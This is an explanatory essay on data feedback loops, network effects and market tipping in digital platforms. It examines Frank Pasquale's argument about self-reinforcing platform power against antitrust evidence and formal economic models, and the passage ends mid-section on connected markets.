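# Network effects and the self-reinforcing power of data-driven platforms: Frank Pasquale's argument and the evidence for it

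## How use can make a platform stronger

A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The telephone is the standard example. Many online services also have a data feedback loop, in which use produces data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more use. Economists, lawyers and regulators use both ideas to explain why one firm so often leads a digital market. In *United States v. Google* (2024), the federal antitrust case over web search, the court found that Google's share of general search queries in the United States had grown from 80% in 2009 to about 89% in 2020. Many leading digital firms run platforms, which bring together groups such as buyers and sellers or readers and advertisers. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale argues that heavy use itself makes dominant platforms more powerful, because it improves their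 predictions, attracts more use, and leaves rivals and users with little leverage.

### The record of one search

Suppose someone types "driping tap repair" into Google. Google's programs have already followed links from page to page and copied a large part of the web into an index, the database that supplies the results. Google corrects the spelling using software that engineers built from misspellings in earlier queries and in text across the web. It then pulls tens of thousands of candidate pages from the index, scores a few hundred closely, and shows about ten.

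The user then hovers over the first link, clicks the third, comes back after four seconds, clicks the fifth, and does not return. Google keeps a record of this, usually called click-and-query data. In deciding what Google must do after losing the antitrust case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described one large store of such records, called Glue, as a "super query log". Glue holds the text and language of the query, the user's location and type of device, the links and other features that appeared on the page, and the clicks, hovers and time spent there.

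One visit proves little, because a quick return might mean that the page was useless or that it answered the question at a glance. Over many users, though, quick returns from the third link and long stays on the fifth suggest which page people with a dripping tap want. Navboost, one of the signals Google uses to rank pages, combines this evidence. It works like a huge table that matches queries to the pages people clicked, and it draws on 13 months of records. Earlier users' clicks may move the fifth link into third place, giving the next person who types the query a better page.

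### Network effects and the data feedback loop

*Network Effects* (Evans and Schmalensee, 2017) traces the economics of network effects to Jeffrey Rohlfs's 1974 work on early telephone service. A telephone was useless if nobody else had one, and each new subscriber gave the existing subscribers one more person to call. Economists call this a direct network effect, because users gain from the presence of other users like themselves. Once a network has enough subscribers, known as critical mass, its growth attracts more subscribers.

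An indirect network effect operates between two different groups. Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole observed in 2003 that many markets with network effects have two distinct sides that benefit from meeting on a common platform. On a restaurant booking site, for example, diners and restaurants each want more of the other in their own city.

The network effects between users and advertisers on a search engine are lopsided. Advertisers want more users, but as the antitrust scholar Yun points out in *Does Antitrust Have Digital Blind Spots?*, users mostly do not come for the advertisements. Advertisers would also rather have fewer other advertisers around, because a rival bidding on "iPhone case" drives up the price of that slot.

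The data feedback loop resembles a network effect, since more users can again mean a better product, but the users who matter are different ones. The economists Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, write the value of a product to today's customer as, in simplified form,

s + f(N)

where s is what the product is worth with no learning at all, N is the number of customers the firm has served in the past, and f is the learning function, which turns that experience into extra value until it reaches a ceiling. For a telephone, N would have to count the people connected now. If half the subscribers cancelled tomorrow, the telephone would lose much of its worth the same day. If half of Google's users left tomorrow, the 13 months of records would still be there, and the remaining users would see much the same results until the records went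 stale.

Someone buying a games console must guess which console her friends and the game studios will choose, because a wrong guess leaves her with few games and nobody to play with. Economists call this a coordination problem, in which people might all prefer to move to a better product, yet nobody wants to move alone. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, gives the classified-ads site Craigslist as an example. Any one seller could leave easily, but buyers and sellers who do not know each other have no way to leave together. Someone choosing a search engine does not have this problem, because she benefits from how other people have already used it and can compare two search engines on the results they give her today.

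### Learning from everyone and learning from one person

The learning described so far passes from some users to others. Hagiu and Wright call this across-user learning, and their example is Google Maps, which uses the movements of all drivers to improve the traffic forecast that each driver sees. Within-user learning improves the product only for the person who supplied the data. Google's Nest thermostat, for example, learns when its owner likes the house warm. This kind of learning creates no network effect, but it gives the owner a reason to stay, since a new thermostat would have to learn her preferences from scratch.

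A service can learn both from a user's own habits and from everyone else's data, and then its users have to guess what others will choose, as telephone users do. A user who expects a service to learn her habits also expects to become attached to it, so she should choose the one that other people's data will improve most. Hagiu and Wright think that Google search probably has real network effects for this reason, even though people can try Microsoft's Bing for free. They find the same problem when a product keeps improving while its buyers are still using it. In later slides, however, Hagiu lists Google search among the services where coordination is irrelevant. Which description fits better depends on how much knowledge of the person searching improves the results.

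Neither kind of learning continues forever. Returns to data are how much a service's quality improves when it gets more data, which is the slope of f in the formula above. On a traffic map, the first few phones on a road show whether the cars are moving, and the five-hundredth adds almost nothing. In *United States v. Google*, the computer scientist Douglas Oard testified that a search engine with very little data improves faster and faster as it gets more, until the improvement slows. Pandu Nayak, a Google search executive, said that each additional piece of data is worth less than the last, although the total value still rises slowly. If both are right, a rival's position on the curve of f matters more than the ratio of its data to the leader's.

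The curve also differs from query to query. Many people search for how to fix a dripping tap, but few search for the cartridge that fits one discontinued tap. Even the largest service may have only a handful of clicks to learn from for a long-tail query like that.

### What holds users and keeps rivals out

Large firms can also have advantages that don't come from data or network effects, such as economies of scale, and the different kinds are easily confused. A firm has economies of scale when the cost of serving each customer falls as the number of customers grows. This saves the producer money, whereas a network effect makes the product more valuable to users. A newspaper, for example, pays its reporters the same whether it sells a thousand copies or a million. Similarly, a search engine's cost of copying the web into an index doesn't depend on how many people use it.

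A switching cost is what a user loses or must spend to move to a rival. Changing banks, for example, means redirecting a salary and a dozen regular payments. Most switching costs stay about the same over the years, but those from within-user learning grow with use.

Multi-homing, the use of several competing services at once, lowers switching costs and weakens network effects. A person with two messaging apps on her phone can try the newer one with a few friends and keep the older one for everybody else. Evans and Schmalensee think messaging apps and social networks have repeatedly lost their users this way, a few friends at a time. They add that network effects also work in reverse, since each departure gives the people who remain another reason to go, as in a dying shopping mall.

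When these forces all favour one firm, a market may tip, moving from several competitors to one dominant firm. Home video recorders are the usual example. Film studios released more titles for the format that more households owned, more households then bought that format, and VHS drove out Betamax. Markets with network effects do not always tip, however. Games consoles have network effects too, but Yun notes that PlayStation, Xbox and Nintendo have kept competing, helped by the differences between them.

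A barrier to entry, in the strict sense, is an obstacle that a new competitor faces and the incumbent does not. For example, one protects the only café with a lease inside a railway station. American courts use a broader test. In *United States v. Google*, the court counted any market condition that makes entry slower or more costly, and so weakens the threat of competition, regardless of who is responsible for it. The billions of dollars needed to build a search engine clearly count under that test. It is less clear whether they count under the strict definition, because Google has had to spend billions too.

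### The quality loop and the revenue loop

The search about the leaking tap might also have produced an advertisement for a plumber. About 20% of Google's queries bring in its advertising money, and the company doesn't try to sell advertising against the rest. The searches that bring in money feed a second loop. Google records which advertisements people click and which they scroll past, and uses the record to choose better-matched ones, which get more clicks and bring in more money. The money pays for engineers and computers, and for agreements under which phone makers and browser developers set Google as the default search engine, which brings in more searches.

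The court joined the two loops into a single circle of five steps. User data improves the results; better results attract more users and make advertising more profitable; advertisers follow; revenue rises; and the firm spends the revenue on distribution and investment, which bring in more data. This is a convincing description of Google's business, but it obscures an important difference between the loops. In the quality loop, data improves the service, which attracts users. In the revenue loop, data makes advertising more profitable, and the firm spends the money to gain more use. The revenue loop can therefore continue after more data has stopped improving the service. A firm that would learn almost nothing about dripping taps from another billion clicks can still outbid a smaller rival for the default position on a phone.

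This also qualifies Yun's point that users attract advertisers but not the reverse. Users do not choose a search engine for its advertisers, as he says, but the advertisers' money pays for better results or for a search box already installed on the phones users buy.

Using data can also weaken the quality loop. In PYMNTS's *Economists Challenge the 'Data Equals Power' Narrative*, the economist Taylor says that a firm that uses data mainly to extract value from its users, rather than to improve the product, gives people little reason to come, which breaks the cycle. That seems right where users can easily leave, but if a default setting or switching costs keep them there, the firm may extract a good deal of value before anyone leaves.

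### Is learning from data a network effect?

Economists disagree about what to call this. Yun says that search has no network effect among its users, because a person searching has no reason to care whether others use the same site. More data improves the results only if the firm invests money and skill in using it, so he prefers the term "data opportunity". He also objects to calling the result a barrier to entry. If using data to improve a product were a barrier, hiring talented people would be one too, and the term would no longer be useful to competition authorities.

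The cost of investment distinguishes these platforms from the telephone, where a new subscriber benefits the others without further effort by the company. But this cost does not show that the loop is weak. If a firm can make the investment profitable because it has more users than its rivals, its advantage still comes from use. Such a barrier is not in itself an offence. Under American law, whether a firm has monopoly power and whether it has kept that power by unlawful conduct are separate questions.

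In 2017, Evans and Schmalensee wrote that they knew of no rigorous theory or evidence that data adds "extra" network effects, although they allowed that it might matter in particular cases. Hagiu and Wright have since supplied a theory, a formal model in which a firm learns from the customers it wins in one period and goes on winning. Others think that the authorities have taken data too lightly. *The Networks of Control*, a magazine essay published by IAI, disputes the claim by Google's then chairman that competition is "one click away", and cites the more than $4.5 billion that Microsoft spent on Bing as a sign that entry was not so easy. That spending shows that entry was expensive, but it is weaker evidence about data, because the money bought algorithms and computing capacity, which would have cost a great deal anyway.

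Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Data-enabled learning*, accept the term "data network effect" where what a firm learns from some users improves the product for others, but they expect the effect to be weaker than that of a telephone network. A firm that lacks data can sometimes buy it or write better algorithms, while a firm that lacks subscribers has to win them. Learning often stops after a fairly small number of customers. Users seldom foresee how other people's data will improve a product, so expected growth protects the leader less. The leader also has to keep working on the data for the feedback loop to operate at all. Hagiu and Wright also warn against attributing the results of ordinary network effects to data. For example, travellers write TripAdvisor reviews for other travellers to read. The reviews look like data, but the site would have them even if the company learned nothing from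 its users' behaviour.

The court in the Google case used the term "a type of network effect". The term matters to a competition authority because the remedy depends on the kind of problem. If the problem is coordination, users may be stuck with an inferior product because none of them will switch unless others do. It then helps to let them reach one another across rival services, as telephone companies do when they connect each other's calls. If the problem is that one firm has learned more than its rivals, the obvious remedy is to make it share the data it learned from. But Hagiu and Wright caution that a rival who expects free data may compete less hard for its own customers, so sharing can leave consumers worse off.

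Ribera Martínez (2026), in *Computational Presumptions Applied to AI Markets*, argues that regulators who forbid firms to combine data across services are applying rules made for older platforms, which don't account for the differences between across-user and within-user learning in AI. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026) ended in July 2026 with a decision on how Google must share anonymised search data with rivals, including AI chatbots that offer search. A rival can use these records to learn what people with dripping taps tend to click, which is across-user learning, but not what one returning customer prefers, which is within-user learning.

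## Pasquale's argument, step by step

Frank Pasquale's case against Google relies on both kinds of learning. He built it over about ten years in a blog post, law review articles, a book and essays for general readers. The earliest short version is a list, *Seven Reasons to Doubt Competition in the General Search Engine Market* (Pasquale, 2009), which he wrote in response to journalists who kept announcing the next "Google killer".

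Three of his reasons concern how much people use a search engine. The more searches an engine handles, the better it can adjust its results, even area by area. It also learns what each person tends to mean. If someone who often looks up recipes types "cake", they probably want a dessert and not the rock band Cake. Finally, advertisers go where the users are. Pasquale compares their choice with picking a dating service in a town of 100 people. The service with ten members may have a wonderful matching method, but most people will prefer the one with seventy. Economists would call these three effects across-user learning, within-user learning and an indirect network effect.

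The other four reasons would protect a large search engine even if its results never improved with use. Its algorithm is a trade secret, and content to search can be expensive to license. Searchers tend to stay with the search engine they are used to. Advertisers find it hard to use what they have learned from Google's advertising system in campaigns on other search engines. So the failure of a Google rival does not by itself show that data was the cause.

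In *Privacy, Antitrust, and Power*, Pasquale (2013) reduced the list to two causes. Running a search engine or a social network takes enormous computing capacity and storage, and the dominant firms have a "self-reinforcing data advantage", so he expects little competition in either market. A user who wants to leave also can't easily ask all her friends to move to a new network with her, and she can't take away the training she has given Google through years of searches. Google would have to export both the data and the algorithms that use it, and either may be useless without the other.

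*Paradoxes of Digital Antitrust* (Pasquale, 2013) gives the fullest account of how the data advantage grows. It criticises the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two agencies that enforce American competition law, for closing an investigation of Google's search results in January 2013. Pasquale argues that the most-used search engine collects the most data from clicks and keeps it secret. A rival can't recreate that data by running billions of searches on Google, because Google's terms of service forbid it and Google would easily notice. He calls the outcome a "Matthew effect", a term that the sociologist Robert Merton took from the Gospel verse in which those who have much receive more.

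Put in order, these texts and his later ones make the following argument.

1. A general search engine or a large social network needs computing capacity that few firms can afford.
2. The more people use such a service, the more it learns about what they want and the better it serves them.
3. The leading firm keeps its data and methods secret, so rivals cannot learn from them.
4. Users who leave lose their friends, their history or the service's knowledge of their tastes.
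5. Most users do not compare services, and they cannot tell when a service works against their interests.
6. Advertisers, merchants and websites have to go where the users are.
7. The law should check private power of this kind, even when the firm won it fairly and charges users nothing.

Pasquale concludes that a serious rival is unlikely to appear, that users and dependent businesses have little leverage over the leading platform, and that public authorities should therefore monitor it and, where necessary, restrain it.

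Every item on the list except the last is a factual claim that could prove false. The last is a judgement about what law is for. Pasquale makes this judgement openly, writing that antitrust and privacy law should address imbalances of power rather than efficiency or consent.

Pasquale's argument depends most on the claim about learning from use, but he offers little evidence for it. He quotes Peter Norvig, a senior scientist at Google: "We don't have better algorithms than everyone else; we just have more data." Norvig's admission doesn't show how much data a rival would need. A search engine with a tenth of Google's data might be far behind or nearly level, depending on how quickly returns to data fall. Pasquale himself says that trade secrecy prevents policymakers from finding out how much of a platform's success comes from its employees' ingenuity and how much from its users' training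 of its computers. That is a fair complaint against Google, but it also weakens his own claim that data is the main input.

### The view that users choose and can leave

In the neoclassical account of markets, firms compete to offer what buyers want, and buyers' choices reveal what they value. Pasquale illustrates this with a car buyer who picks a Volvo over a Ford because it is safer in a crash. A person who values privacy can likewise choose DuckDuckGo, a search engine that does not collect personal data. If most people stay with Google, they show that they care more about something else. On this view, a government that limits data collection overrides people's choice. Such limits may also push firms to merge, since a merged firm can use data that separate firms would not be allowed to share.

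The legal scholar Robert Bork made a broader version of this argument in 1978. He argued that an exceptional firm should attract a mass of customers, so a large market share may be evidence of productivity, and a law that punishes it removes the greatest reward for competing well. Bork and Sidak (2012) applied this reasoning to search in *Internet Search and the Antitrust Treatment of Google*. They argue that Google would adopt a way of ranking pages only if it helped to attract and keep users. Its competitors do the same, and also offer specialised searches, which suggests to them that the practice has merit. If Google gains market share this way, even at its competitors' expense, they see no reason for the law to intervene. Pasquale points out that Google commissioned their work, which is a good reason to read it carefully but doesn't refute their argument. Yun likewise treats network effects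 as a feature of some markets, and thinks nobody should assume they are a market failure.

Pasquale accepts more of this than his tone suggests. He agrees that people come to Google and Facebook for well-tuned, personal results, and he describes the dominant services as far superior to their competitors. But while Bork and Sidak take the fact that users stay as a sign of satisfaction, Pasquale thinks it shows that the alternatives are worse, partly because fewer people use them. He suggests replacing Google's slogan, that competition is one click away, with "worse alternatives are one click away".

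Both accounts predict that nearly everybody will use Google, so its market share doesn't show which is right. Giving a rival the same data should close much of the gap in quality if Pasquale is right, but most of the gap should remain if Google leads because it has better engineers.

Pasquale also calls search a "credence service", meaning one whose quality customers often can't judge even after using it, like legal advice. This conflicts with the data feedback loop unless users notice useless answers but not biased ones, because better results won't attract people who can't recognise them. A shopper can tell when results have nothing to do with the product she wants, but not when Google has moved a competing shopping site from the first page to the fifth. If so, once a rival's answers are good enough, further improvement would attract few people, and habit or default settings would explain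 more of Google's hold on users than learning from their data does.

### Power over rivals and power over users

Pasquale testified before a congressional committee in 2008, and he recalls that nearly every member who questioned him assumed that a few people in their twenties could build an alternative to Google in a garage. He responds with evidence of how hard that would be. Google had up to a million computers, according to one book, and its data centres used as much electricity as Salt Lake City. European governments had set aside about $450 million for a search project called Quaero, which failed. A start-up with valuable search technology was far more likely to sell to Google than to displace it.

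Like Microsoft's spending on Bing, these examples show that entry is expensive but give little evidence about the role of clicks. Pasquale's argument that use itself keeps rivals out also requires that extra data still improve results at the scale where rivals operate, and that rivals have no other way to learn the same things.

A reader who commented on a repost of the 2009 list agreed that nobody would beat Google at general search, but thought that general search would come to matter less. He wrote that the big American television networks once had almost all the viewers, then suffered badly when cable split the audience. Pasquale had also predicted many start-ups in specialised search. By 2013 he was warning that Google could use its general search engine to gain power over those fields too.

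Pasquale's most direct statement linking use to power is in *The Black Box Society* (2015, p. 14): "The more we rely on search engines and social networks" to find what we want, "the more influence they wield." His reason is that a firm that includes, excludes and ranks things for many people shapes what they see, as when Amazon decides which books to put first or Facebook decides which political stories to highlight. This influence does not depend on better predictions, so a search engine that had stopped learning years ago would still have it as long as people relied on it.

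The same book compares users to people on the wrong side of a one-way mirror, because they know almost nothing about how large firms use the details they hold about people's lives. According to Pasquale, a firm can maintain this secrecy by locking information away, relying on laws that oblige others to keep it confidential, or burying it, for example by answering a request with 30 million pages of documents. He gives the example of YouTube, which Google owns. It regularly ranked above other video sites in Google's results, and nobody outside the company could check whether it deserved to.

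In *When Antitrust Becomes Pro-Trust*, Pasquale (2017) argues that users can't easily protect themselves by leaving a platform. Someone fed up with Facebook may have to download his pictures and upload them to another network, lose the comments on them, and prove his identity again on every site where he logged in with his Facebook account. Then he has to persuade his friends to come too. Pasquale calls this coordination problem nearly insurmountable, which is too strong if Evans and Schmalensee are right that users have often left such networks in small groups.

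Pasquale is more persuasive about people's limited attention. A rider who is late for a train won't try an unfamiliar taxi app to save three dollars, even though riders as a group might save millions if they all did. Uber could therefore raise its prices somewhat before many riders left, although its defenders told Pasquale that riders would switch to another app if it charged too much.

A platform that knows its users well can also exploit them individually. Pasquale borrows the idea of a "pain point", the highest price a particular person will pay, from the legal scholar Nathan Newman. A seller who could find each customer's pain point would charge exactly that much and hide that others had paid less. Data can help a platform do this long after it has stopped improving the product. So power over users doesn't require high returns to data, as long as users find it hard to leave and seldom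 compare prices.

### Functional sovereignty

Businesses that depend on a platform are in a different position, which Pasquale described in December 2017 in *From Territorial to Functional Sovereignty*, a post on the LPE Project's law and political economy blog. Functional sovereignty is his term for a platform's power to set and enforce rules for those who depend on it. He was describing a firm that has gone from being one trader among many to being the main organiser and supervisor of a market. Amazon, for example, settles disputes between buyers and sellers, which courts used to do. He imagines Airbnb moving from regulating room rentals to regulating whole houses, and eventually to planning cities.

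At Amazon, this power begins with the indirect network effect between merchants and shoppers, and disputes between them add to it. Amazon has a reason to listen to a buyer with hundreds of past purchases, because she can threaten to shop elsewhere. A small shop that she has used once has much less reason to listen. Merchants who pay Amazon more are more likely to appear high in its search results, and Pasquale suspects that Amazon may also favour them when a customer complains. He adds that American law has made it harder for consumers to sue, for instance by allowing companies to send complaints to private arbitration. It is therefore rational for buyers to take their complaints to Amazon, and each time they do, they depend on it a little more.

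Very little of this needs data. If everyone in a town shopped in one market square, the owner of the square would have much the same power over the stallholders. Pasquale describes the extra advantage that data gives a platform's owner in his 2018 *American Affairs* essay, *Tech Platforms and the Knowledge Problem*. He quotes Stacy Mitchell of the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an American research and advocacy group, who says that Amazon tracks the sales of products that other merchants post and then starts selling many of the most popular ones itself.

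Pasquale's example for Google is a weather search. Someone who types "weather" into a phone sees Google's own forecast fill the screen. If Google had linked to three forecasting sites in that space, they would have gained visitors and advertising revenue, and might have competed to offer something better. Pasquale mentions WeatherSpark, which used to show the movement of storms beautifully and no longer does, but he doesn't show that Google was the cause.

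Pasquale's point about dependent businesses is his best reply to the slogan that competition is one click away. He notes that the complaints that led to the FTC's investigation came from websites that wanted people to find them, not from people searching. A searcher who dislikes Google can try Bing in a few seconds, but a shop whose customers all use Google can't make them switch.

The comparison with a state has limits. Amazon can expel a merchant and ruin her business, but it can't jail her, and a legislature can change the rules that Amazon applies.

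### The kind of evidence he offers

In *Two Narratives of Platform Capitalism* (2016), Pasquale starts with a story that many economists tell about firms such as Uber and Airbnb. In this story, platforms make it cheaper for buyers and sellers to find each other, so more people compete to provide services and quality improves, while regulation tends to protect established firms. Pasquale thinks that disputing the facts one at a time will not dislodge this story from policymakers' minds, so he tells a different one.

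Pasquale models his argument on the reply to the "tragedy of the commons", the story in which people who share a resource ruin it because each takes too much. For decades economists cited this story as a reason for private property. The legal scholar Carol Rose answered with a "comedy of the commons", about resources that people share successfully. By Pasquale's own account, facts also supported the new story, because researchers had found real commons that did not end in ruin. He quotes the scholar Simon Stern's warning that a satisfying ending can lead people to accept a story too readily. That warning also applies to the story of a platform that keeps growing stronger.

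In the other texts he relies on company statements, contracts, agency records, press reports and analogies with industries such as insurance and credit rating. This evidence is enough for some of his claims. Google's terms of service are good evidence of what it forbids its rivals to do. The FTC's statement supports his complaint that the agency barely explained its decision, since it ran to four pages although the agency's staff had reportedly written more than 100. But Pasquale did not measure how much another million queries would improve a search engine, or how many people would leave Facebook if they could take their friends along, and contracts and press reports cannot establish either.

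Pasquale allows that Google and Facebook may have needed to intrude on people's privacy to get the data that makes their services so good, or that they may intrude simply because they already dominate their markets and can get away with it. Since the firms are so secretive, he writes, we may never know how necessary the intrusion is. The difference is important to his argument, because in the second case the data would result from the firms' power rather than cause it.

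### Jeffersonians and Hamiltonians

In American Affairs, Pasquale divides people who think the platforms are too powerful into two camps, based on what they would do about it. He names the camps after Thomas Jefferson, who distrusted concentrated power, and Alexander Hamilton, who wanted strong national institutions. Jeffersonians would break up the largest firms. Matt Stoller and Barry Lynn of the Open Markets Institute, for example, wanted the FTC to split Facebook and re-establish Instagram and WhatsApp as competing networks. Hamiltonians accept large firms, and some welcome them, but want better rules for how they behave, like those for electricity and telephone companies.

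Pasquale shows how the two camps can interpret the same event differently. When Facebook restricted the data that outside developers could take from it, a Jeffersonian saw a monopolist hoarding data that future start-ups would need, while a Hamiltonian saw a company finally keeping people's data away from hackers and shady data brokers.

The writer Evgeny Morozov, whom Pasquale places among the Hamiltonians, believes in the data feedback loop at least as firmly as Pasquale does. He thinks Google and Facebook are natural monopolies because pooling the data from all their tasks makes them better at each one, so he opposes splitting them up. A strong loop may be an argument against a break-up, since dividing the data would make the service worse. If the loop is weak, a break-up harms users less, but it is also harder to attribute the firm's position to its data.

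Pasquale tries to draw on both camps. He would let a firm grow when it needs the size to solve a real problem, such as finding the best routes for a fleet of self-driving cars, but not when growth mainly gives it more bargaining power over customers or suppliers. But the same data often serves both purposes. When Google bought Waze, a traffic app, it gained driving data that might help it develop self-driving cars, and it also strengthened its control of online maps.

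### From audits to break-ups

His early remedies would not have broken up the platforms. In 2008 he and the legal scholar Oren Bracha discussed a federal search commission that could examine Google's rankings. They suggested the closed court that oversees American intelligence surveillance as one model for protecting the company's secrets.

In 2013 Pasquale added a proposal to require companies that build profiles of people to report to a third party on how they use the information, who buys it and how they keep it secure. He borrowed the idea from American health law, under which patients can ask for a list of those who have received their records in the past six years. He also wanted regulators to look for signs that a platform was shutting out firms in neighbouring fields. He wanted to keep Google from excluding specialised search services, and was explicit that he did not aim to bring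 about another Google.

In the same year Pasquale called for a technical committee like the one American authorities had set up after their case against Microsoft. The committee would look for the cause when a website suddenly fell dozens of places in Google's results and had reason to think Google saw it as a rival. Google's outside lawyer had already objected that the company changed its algorithm 500 times a year, so no committee could keep up. Pasquale answered that the reviewers would need to look only at the factors behind one fall. He left open what should happen after a review, but thought that just telling the public about a bias would be useful.

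*The Black Box Society* went further and called for publicly provided alternatives in search and finance. It also turned the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument for free markets against the platforms. Hayek held that no central planner could know enough to run an economy. Pasquale asked why, then, a single company should organise so much of the internet, and said a committed follower of Hayek could easily argue for much tougher antitrust enforcement.

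By 2017 he was attacking the authorities for letting the platforms buy their competitors. They had allowed Facebook to acquire Instagram, reasoning that people could share photos on sites such as Flickr. Pasquale objected that people want to post where their friends are. A year later, in American Affairs, he wrote that the authorities should have blocked the purchases of both Instagram and WhatsApp. He wanted to try the Jeffersonians' structural remedies first, but he expected officials to resist undoing old mergers. For firms that remain whole, he proposed rules like those for utilities. The state could require YouTube to carry certain content, or limit the share that Amazon or Uber takes from each transaction, as regulators often limit health insurers to keeping 15 to 20% of premiums.

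He also wanted social networks to connect with one another, which deals directly with the coordination problem. The limit on fees would help merchants and drivers, and the accounts of data use would help users see through the one-way mirror. None of these measures would do much about the data feedback loop in search. Even if an auditor sworn to secrecy read all of Google's ranking code, a new search engine would still have no clicks to learn from.

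Pasquale expected AI to strengthen the largest platforms. In the LPE Project post, he wrote that as AI improves, buyers and sellers will find it ever more rational to stay with Amazon, much as walkers keep to a path that others have already cleared through a forest. His 2020 book on AI, *New Laws of Robotics*, however, mainly argues that AI should assist professionals instead of replacing them, that it should never pass itself off as human, and that people should always be able to find out who made, controls and owns it.

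## What formal models show about tipping

If heavy use improves a service, as Pasquale argues, the leading firm starts each new round of competition with an advantage. That advantage won't necessarily grow until the market tips, because other forces work against it. For example, old data goes stale, and some people prefer the smaller service. Economists use formal models to work out, under stated assumptions, how strong the advantage would have to be relative to these forces for the market to tip. The models can't measure how strong either is in a real market.

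### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration and do not describe a real market. Two free search engines compete over many rounds, and the leader's results are better by an amount g, the quality gap. People also have preferences of their own, and t stands for how attached they are to their own service. The larger t is, the fewer people a given gap will move. The leader's share of users is

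1/2 + g/(2t)

If t is 2 and the gap is 0.2, the leader has 55% of users and its rival has 45%.

Two things change the gap before the next round. A share d of it ages away, as web pages change and old clicks stop being a good guide. Each firm also learns from the people who used it, and L stands for how much their data helps. The leader's margin over its rival is g/t of all users, or ten percentage points here, so its extra learning adds L × g/t to the gap. The next gap is therefore

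g(1 − d + L/t)

Let d be 0.2. If L is 0.5, the bracket comes to 1.05 and the gap grows by 5% a round. The leader has every user once the gap reaches 2, which takes about 48 rounds. If L is 0.3, the bracket comes to 0.95 and the gap shrinks by 5% a round, halving in about 14 rounds. The data feedback loop operates in both cases, but the market tips only if L/t is larger than d, which here means L above 0.4.

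The size of the first lead affects only the timing. With L at 0.5, a leader that starts with 50.5% of users needs 95 rounds instead of 48, but it still takes the whole market. With L at 0.3, even a leader with 90% gradually falls back towards half. A large market share on a single date therefore doesn't show that a market is tipping. Attachment helps the smaller firm, because loyal users keep supplying it with data. If t rises from 2 to 3, the growing gap starts to shrink.

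If each firm must give the other 40% of its data, then out of every 100 users' records the leader has its own 55 plus 18 of its rival's, for a total of 73. The rival has 45 plus 22, for a total of 67. The leader's margin falls from ten records to six, so L/t becomes 0.6L/t, and the gap shrinks by 5% a round instead of growing by 5%. With these numbers, sharing more than 20% would stop the market from tipping.

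The example makes two simplifications that matter. L never falls, so data from the hundredth round helps as much as data from the first. Neither firm makes any decisions, whereas real firms choose how much to spend on improvement and what to charge. The published models differ mainly in how they handle these two points.

### When firms choose how much to improve

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, study two firms that offer a free service and earn revenue in proportion to their users, for instance from advertising. The firms take turns to invest in quality. Improving the service by an amount x costs

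γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

where D is the firm's share of users in the previous round, γ is how hard it is to improve the service, and α is how much user data helps. If α is 0.5, a firm with 80% of users pays an extra 0.1 for each unit of improvement, and a firm with 20% pays an extra 0.4. Data doesn't improve anything by itself in this model. It makes improvement cheaper for a firm that is willing to pay, which takes care of Yun's objection that data is worth nothing without investment.

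Each firm plans ahead and expects the other to do the same. The firm with more users invests more, its lead grows, and its next improvement costs even less. Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that almost any initial lead ends in dominance over a long enough period. Both firms have some users as long as the quality gap is between −1 and 1, a range 2 units wide. But with α at 0.4 and γ at 1, as in one of their illustrations, their formula implies that both firms keep users for 30 rounds only if the starting gap falls within a range less than 0.13 wide. Any positive α eventually leads to this result. The proof is least complete for patient firms that start almost level in a market with no end date, where the economists rely partly on numerical calculations.

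After the market tips, both firms stop innovating. The smaller firm gives up because it knows that the leader can match any improvement at a lower cost. The leader then has all the users and would gain nothing from a better service, so it stops too. It keeps collecting data, which now deters any rival from returning. If α is at least 0.5, a firm without users never tries to win them back, because even its first small improvement would cost more than the revenue it generated that round. If the firms care little about the future, the smaller one keeps investing a little, and the leader cancels the gain on its next turn.

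Pasquale worries about what a dominant platform can do to the people who depend on it, while Prüfer and Schottmüller worry about improvements that nobody makes. But improvement stops completely in their model because they assume that the number of users is fixed and that each brings in the same revenue however good the service is. A monopolist that could charge more for better results, or get people to search more often, would have a reason to keep improving.

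They also consider a service whose quality decays unless the firm maintains it. If it keeps a fraction μ of its quality from one round to the next, they prove that the market tips when

μ(μ + α/(2γ)) > 1

With α at 0.4 and γ at 1, this condition holds as long as the service loses less than about 9.5% of its quality each round. The leader then keeps investing after it has won, though very little. Decay weakens the main result. Any benefit from data is enough to tip the market when quality doesn't decay, but when it does, the proof requires the benefit to be large compared with the rate of decay, much as L/t had to exceed d. Only measurement can settle whether the benefit is that large.

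The cost formula also depends on a firm's share of users, not their number. A search engine with 10% of users has the same handicap in a market of a thousand people as in one of a billion. If returns to data diminish, a firm may learn nearly as much from 10% of a billion people as from all of them. A smaller α could represent this, but the theory provides no basis for choosing its value.

### Why quality must have no ceiling

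Economists had studied a similar process long before search engines. An aircraft maker's costs fall as its workers gain experience, so the firm that has built the most planes can build the next one most cheaply. In a 1994 model by Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan, costs fall with total past output until they reach a minimum. If that takes 1,000 planes, a firm that has built 5,000 has no cost advantage over one that has built 1,000. As long as the firm that is behind sells something in every period, it eventually catches up and the two firms share the market.

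Prüfer and Schottmüller get a different result because quality in their model can rise without limit. The leader's larger stock of data makes the next improvement cheaper, however good its service already is. They acknowledge that if quality had an upper limit, the smaller firm would start to catch up once the leader approached that limit. Much of the disagreement about tipping is over whether such a limit exists and how close the leading firms already are to it.

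The answer probably differs from product to product. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, say that a smart thermostat soon has little left to learn. They think this helps explain why Nest, the first such product, now has strong competitors in ecobee and Honeywell. By contrast, a driver-assistance system might become 90% accurate after a moderate amount of driving and need far more to reach 99.99%, but the last step is worth the most because it makes the system safe enough for wide use. Its accuracy would level off early while its value to drivers kept rising. Rare queries may play a similar role in search.

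A firm can also lose its advantage before it reaches any ceiling. If it learns from its data to move a button or add a feature, a rival can see the change and copy it without the data. Improvements hidden inside a ranking system are much harder to copy.

### From one market to the next

Prüfer and Schottmüller call two markets connected if user data from one makes innovation cheaper in the other. Their example is Google Maps. Many people use a search engine to look up places, so Google knew a good deal about what people look for on a map before it offered one. Publishers of paper maps had no such record and could not adjust a printed map for each reader.

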